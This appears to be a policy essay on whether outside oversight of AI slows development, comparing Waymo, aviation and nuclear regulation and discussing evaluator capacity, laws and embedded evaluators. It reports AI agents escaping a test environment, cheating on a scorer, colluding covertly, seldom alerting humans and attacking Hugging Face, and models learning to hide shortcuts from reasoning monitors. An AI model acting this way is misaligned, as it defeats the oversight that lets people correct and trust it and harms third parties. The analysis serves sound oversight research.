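Waymo's safety record is very good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cautions that the result depends on the method, since someone has to decide which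 human drivers and roads are a fair comparison.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with older data. The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where data were limited, Waymo did slightly worse than people. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that some of the variation may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and in its headline calls the human driver a "way too low" standard.

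The record provides much less evidence about deaths, because they are so rare. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, 271 million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely under the human average.

A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with the federal road safety regulator, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them in one day. The company stopped its freeway rides in May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents,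 and that this was its sixth recall. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that freeway rides began to return gradually on 29 July.

The fix was not good enough. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned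 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The ban may have been an overreaction. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) had complained in July that people expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the much worse record of human drivers. Its head, Jonathan Adkins, warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reports. If Waymo's estimate is right, each million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes, so each year of delay to a fleet that would drive 100 million miles a year means about 310 more of them. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of RAND found that allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than people, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save lives under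 most assumptions, and hundreds of thousands over several decades under some.

This is a strong argument against banning Waymo altogether, but the ban covered only freeways, where the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake. Waymo could still operate on city streets, where most of the evidence of its safety comes from. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the public could take freeway rides. All the cars also share the same software, so a fault that sends one of them towards a road crew can affect thousands. A ban on all of Waymo's driving would probably have led to more injuries than it prevented, but the freeway restriction was reasonable until the company could show that its fix worked.

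California's permits made this kind of response possible, but nobody can say how much they contributed to Waymo's low crash rate. Waymo's cars did best in Phoenix, where Arizona had required the least. California did distinguish between companies, though. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise, which never recovered, while Waymo continued operating. The suspension came after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian and the state concluded that the company had withheld video of the crash.

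### Which rules slow an industry least?

| Case | Speed | Safety or privacy | Clear target | Funded regulator | Learning from incidents | Stable requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Passenger numbers grew more than 14-fold from 1970 to 2019, but new designs take years | Risk of death per flight fell by about 97% | Yes | Yes, but it relies on manufacturers' staff | Strong | Mostly |
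| American nuclear plants | Costs soared and orders dried up | Good record, but the effect of the extra rules is unclear | No | Yes, largely from fees | Strong after 1979 | No |
| European privacy law | New apps fell by up to half | Small gain | No | Varies by country | Weak | Yes |
| Driverless cars in California | Later start than in Phoenix, then expansion | Far fewer crashes, but repeated errors at roadworks | Partly | Unclear | Mixed | Still developing |

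The last four columns are judgements, and four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, the contrast between aircraft and reactors suggests that the timing of rule changes matters. The FAA generally judges a new aircraft by the standards in force when the manufacturer applied, so engineers know what they have to meet. Nuclear regulators changed the requirements for plants that were already half built, and builders had to redo finished work. Changing an AI rule midway through a training run could do similar damage, while a change that applied only from the next model would do much less.

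Stable requirements help less if people can't understand them. The European privacy law was public two years before it took effect, but 36% of the developers in the German survey said they lacked knowledge of its details, and one had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was so uncertain. A numerical target like the FAA's would spare AI developers this guesswork, but no one knows how to measure the danger from AI.

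More money for a regulator helps when products are waiting for review, which is why extra reviewers sped up drug approval. They would not have saved a nuclear builder from having to redo concrete work. Learning from incidents seems to help most when the lesson from one accident is applied to every similar product. It also lets a regulator start with a narrower rule and tighten it where problems appear. The weakness of this approach, as Waymo's return to the freeways shows, is that somebody has to check that the lesson worked.

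People who want more regulation can cite aviation and those who want less can cite nuclear power, so it is tempting to choose the industry that supports one's existing view. Both sides can even cite the same industry. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024) describes an odd reversal among American progressives, in which supporters of nuclear power argue that regulation has hardly raised its cost and opponents argue that it has.

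It is fairer to choose a comparison by deciding which features matter before looking at how each case turned out. For a customer-service chatbot, whose mistakes are frequent and mostly small, driverless cars on city streets are a fairly good comparison. For a system that might help someone start a pandemic, reactors and airliners are closer, because one failure could be disastrous. But the engineers who build them understand how the parts fail far better than AI developers understand their models. All four comparisons are weak on pace. An airliner can spend seven years in certification and then fly for decades, whereas seven years ago the most capable language model in the world could barely write a coherent page.

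## Can outside oversight keep up with fast development?

A six-week safety assessment would be very quick for an airliner, but AI companies can release several rival models in that time. To keep up, outside assessors need enough staff and access, and someone has to be able to act on what they find.

### Teams and queues

Suppose the leading companies together make 12 major releases a year, evenly spaced, and each release needs six weeks of outside assessment. One team working all year can assess about 8.7 releases, and two teams can assess about 17.3. A new model is ready every 4.3 weeks, so with one team, the wait for an assessment to begin grows by about 1.7 weeks with each release. A model finished a year after the first waits 20 weeks for its assessment to begin and 26 weeks for it to end. With two teams, each assessment begins as soon as the model is ready and ends six weeks later.

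If the law requires approval before release, companies must wait the 26 weeks. If it doesn't, the model goes on sale at once, and people use it for 26 weeks before an outsider has finished checking it. With four companies that each release a model every 17 weeks, the assessment would appear about nine weeks after the model's successor. The shortage of evaluators therefore reduces either speed or oversight, depending on the law, and a second team would remove most of the problem in both cases.

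Releases also come in bursts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four models between 12 November and 11 December 2025. Two teams could have started on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 immediately, but Claude Opus 4.5 would have waited 30 days and GPT-5.2 19 days. Four teams would have avoided any wait, but at 12 releases a year they would be idle almost two-thirds of the time. Whoever pays for oversight has to accept some idle time, as cities do with fire brigades.

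Extra staff can remove the queue, but each assessment would still take six weeks because testers learn from early results what to look for next. If one company replaced its best model every six weeks, each assessment would end just as the model became outdated. If evaluators did four weeks of the work during training, only two would remain when the model was ready. But they would need access to unfinished models, and would have to repeat some tests if later training changed the results.

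The evaluation group METR published reviews of parts of two Anthropic risk reports roughly 7 to 14 weeks after the reports came out, while Anthropic continued to develop new models. Its review of part of the February 2026 report appeared on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Money may not be METR's main constraint, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. One of its staff has written that companies' reluctance to share access and information limits its work more than its own capacity does.

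### What the rules require

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
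| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation and, for the riskiest models, testing and incident reports | No fixed period |
| Federal review before release | Voluntary | Early access for government testers | Up to 30 days |
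| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal checks, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Yearly audits need far fewer people than a review of every release. If six companies each needed a six-week audit, one team could do them all in 36 weeks. But a company that releases three models a year could launch and replace one between audits.

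The European Union comes closest to outside control. Companies need no approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order it off the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

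In the United States, federal review before release is voluntary. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, reports that several developers agreed in May 2026 to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. According to the trade news site PPC Land, an executive order of 2 June then created a voluntary review process for the most capable models. Government testing can begin up to 30 days before release. A company that plans for it may lose little time, since it can run its own final tests and prepare the launch during those 30 days.

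The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu points out that it mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and Amodei called it just "a start".

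The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of that month the six companies must have an internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could review compliance before its auditor has any findings.

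The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its audit. Desai's company sells accredited audits, so it would gain from stricter qualifications, but accountants have long needed such rules for the same reasons.

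Most of these measures do not make a company wait, so they provide little evidence about whether strong oversight would slow development. Many safety duties may also not apply to some very capable models. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

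### Paperwork and delay

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act differ greatly. For a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at €6,000–7,000 and verification at another €3,000–7,500, together 5–9% of the system's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that year that a small company using such a system could pay up to €400,000. Much of the difference is the expense of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission assumed many companies would already have.

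These figures concern ordinary products such as recruitment software. Paperwork is a much smaller burden for a frontier developer. A company that spends $10 billion a year could employ 50 compliance staff at $400,000 each for 0.2% of its budget. A compulsory six-week wait before each release could affect its competitive position far more. Disclosure rules are therefore weak evidence that oversight slows companies down, even when companies complain about them. Rules that require approval would be a better test.

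### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could shorten reviews by starting before a model is finished. The first step of Amodei's pacing plan depends on them, and he wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models, and to report incidents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff. An outside tester who gets only a finished model may learn what it can do, but not whether the company ignored a warning while building it.

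Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but Karpf considers it a poor comparison because bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. At the largest American banks, examiners work alongside employees all year. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers.

Even this system can fail. The Federal Reserve's own review found that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. AI evaluators without bank supervisors' powers would find it even harder to get problems fixed.

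Anthropic has begun trying the idea. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR sent six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices.

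Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require METR to remove information only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These are good terms, because readers can at least learn that something contentious is missing.

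Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it checks, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant might have to decline an audit over ties like those METR itself discloses: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

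Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which give the company no veto, and that answers part of the criticism. METR also has a policy of not taking payment from companies for such assessments. But the point about withdrawal still stands, because evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for next year's access have a reason to be gentle this year, even if nobody asks them to be. Six people also cannot follow everything at a company with thousands of employees and large numbers of AI agents. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR's staff acknowledged that they had to take many of the company's statements on trust, and that their methods would not work against a developer determined to mislead them.

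Accenture can supply more people but has a different conflict of interest, since it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could greatly expand capacity, but Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If a public body collected a levy from all large developers and distributed the money, evaluators would depend less on any one company. User fees for drug review work in a similar way, though a levy would need safeguards to prevent companies from choosing their own reviewers.

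### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
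| 27 June | A security alert leads to an investigation, but the staff on duty advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the tests |
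| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had seen warning signs for more than six weeks before the break-in, but the people in charge of responding did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. The company acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents trying to cheat on the test helped each other through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most joined to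 learn how the automatic scorer worked, but the scorer did not check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

Before the investigation, people believed that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigation corrected this and also found that companies cannot count on agents to report each other. Platformer reports that a search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting a human.

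However, OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited what they could examine. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and mostly studied the week of 7–13 July, although agents had exchanged messages since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI did provide about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and Greenblatt still calls its cooperation an excellent precedent.

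Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). Fortune argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. America's independent crash investigators would be a good model. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from the investigators, and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites.

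Scrutiny fell behind in two ways in this incident. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering a serious intrusion, before it understood what the agents were doing. The outside report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. A similar delay after a minor incident might not matter, but a more capable group of agents could do far more damage in six weeks.

Better oversight need not have slowed OpenAI much, though. The company believes that the monitoring it already used in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so it could have applied the same monitoring to its research. A longer stop in early July would have delayed one set of tests, whereas by the end of the month OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model. This looks more like poor management than an unavoidable choice between speed and safety.

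A review before release would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a related difficulty for lawmakers, who must decide how to handle serious incidents in testing and training that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the warning signs in May or June, but to prevent the attack they would also have needed someone with the authority to keep the tests from resuming.

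### When a safer-looking model is harder to oversee

Safety measures can weaken oversight, though people usually discuss how either one affects speed. For example, a person or program that reads a model's written reasoning can sometimes catch a plan to cheat, but only if the model writes it down.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied entirely on the written reasoning would have missed the unmentioned ones.

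One accidental run is limited evidence, but OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment (Baker et al., *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). They penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With strong enough optimisation, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so it gives up one way of discouraging bad behaviour to keep the evidence of it. Whether this is a real trade-off depends on how a penalty would affect the total number of shortcuts the model takes. Suppose it cut the total from 100 to 50. With Google's percentages, the number of shortcuts the model doesn't mention in its reasoning would still rise from about 11 to 18. The model would misbehave less often, but a monitor would miss more of its misbehaviour. A developer might reasonably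 accept this if the remaining shortcuts were minor, but if one of them could cause a disaster, it would be better to have more misbehaviour that people could see and stop.

Oversight can also reduce safety, because every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company laptops in company offices, as Anthropic does, but evaluators then depend more on the company they are checking.

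### Using AI to check AI

People cannot read everything AI agents write. The METR and Redwood investigators relied on AI models to search the records of just one week of activity by 1,200 agents, and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for.

AI monitors can make oversight affordable by reducing how many tasks people have to check. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, 100 of them dangerous. If a person needed 10 minutes to check each task, a company would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. If an AI monitor caught 90 of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand, people would have to check only about 1,090 alerts, which 23 reviewers could do. But 10 dangerous tasks a day would still get through, and that number could rise quickly if agents learn what the monitor misses.

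Monitors that read a model's internal activity might be harder to fool than those that read only its words. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving workable. The team will focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

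Such tools could help with Google's problem, since a model's internal activity might reveal a shortcut that its written reasoning left out. But if developers trained a model to satisfy an internal monitor, it might learn to hide its intentions from that monitor too. To keep the monitor's readings useful as evidence, developers would probably have to leave at least some of them out of training.

AI investigators also have biases. The METR and Redwood team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face incident, even though agents running the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, an AI analyst did not say explicitly that an agent had behaved deceptively, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The team found no sign that either analyst was deliberately protecting the agent. Using models from several developers would reduce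 the risk of shared blind spots, but each company would have to let its rivals' models read its confidential records.

People also have to test the monitors. METR had one employee spend three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and later sent another to OpenAI for three weeks with a colleague from Redwood. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Testing monitors is a more efficient use of scarce experts than having them read agents' records, because fixing one weakness can improve the checking of millions of tasks. But a company's monitor provides outside oversight only if outsiders can test it and see its results.

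AI tools may also speed up the development that evaluators are trying to follow. If these tools cut an assessment from six weeks to three, the single team in the first example could assess 17 releases a year, enough to cover the original 12. If AI also helped companies double their releases to 24, the team would fall behind again.
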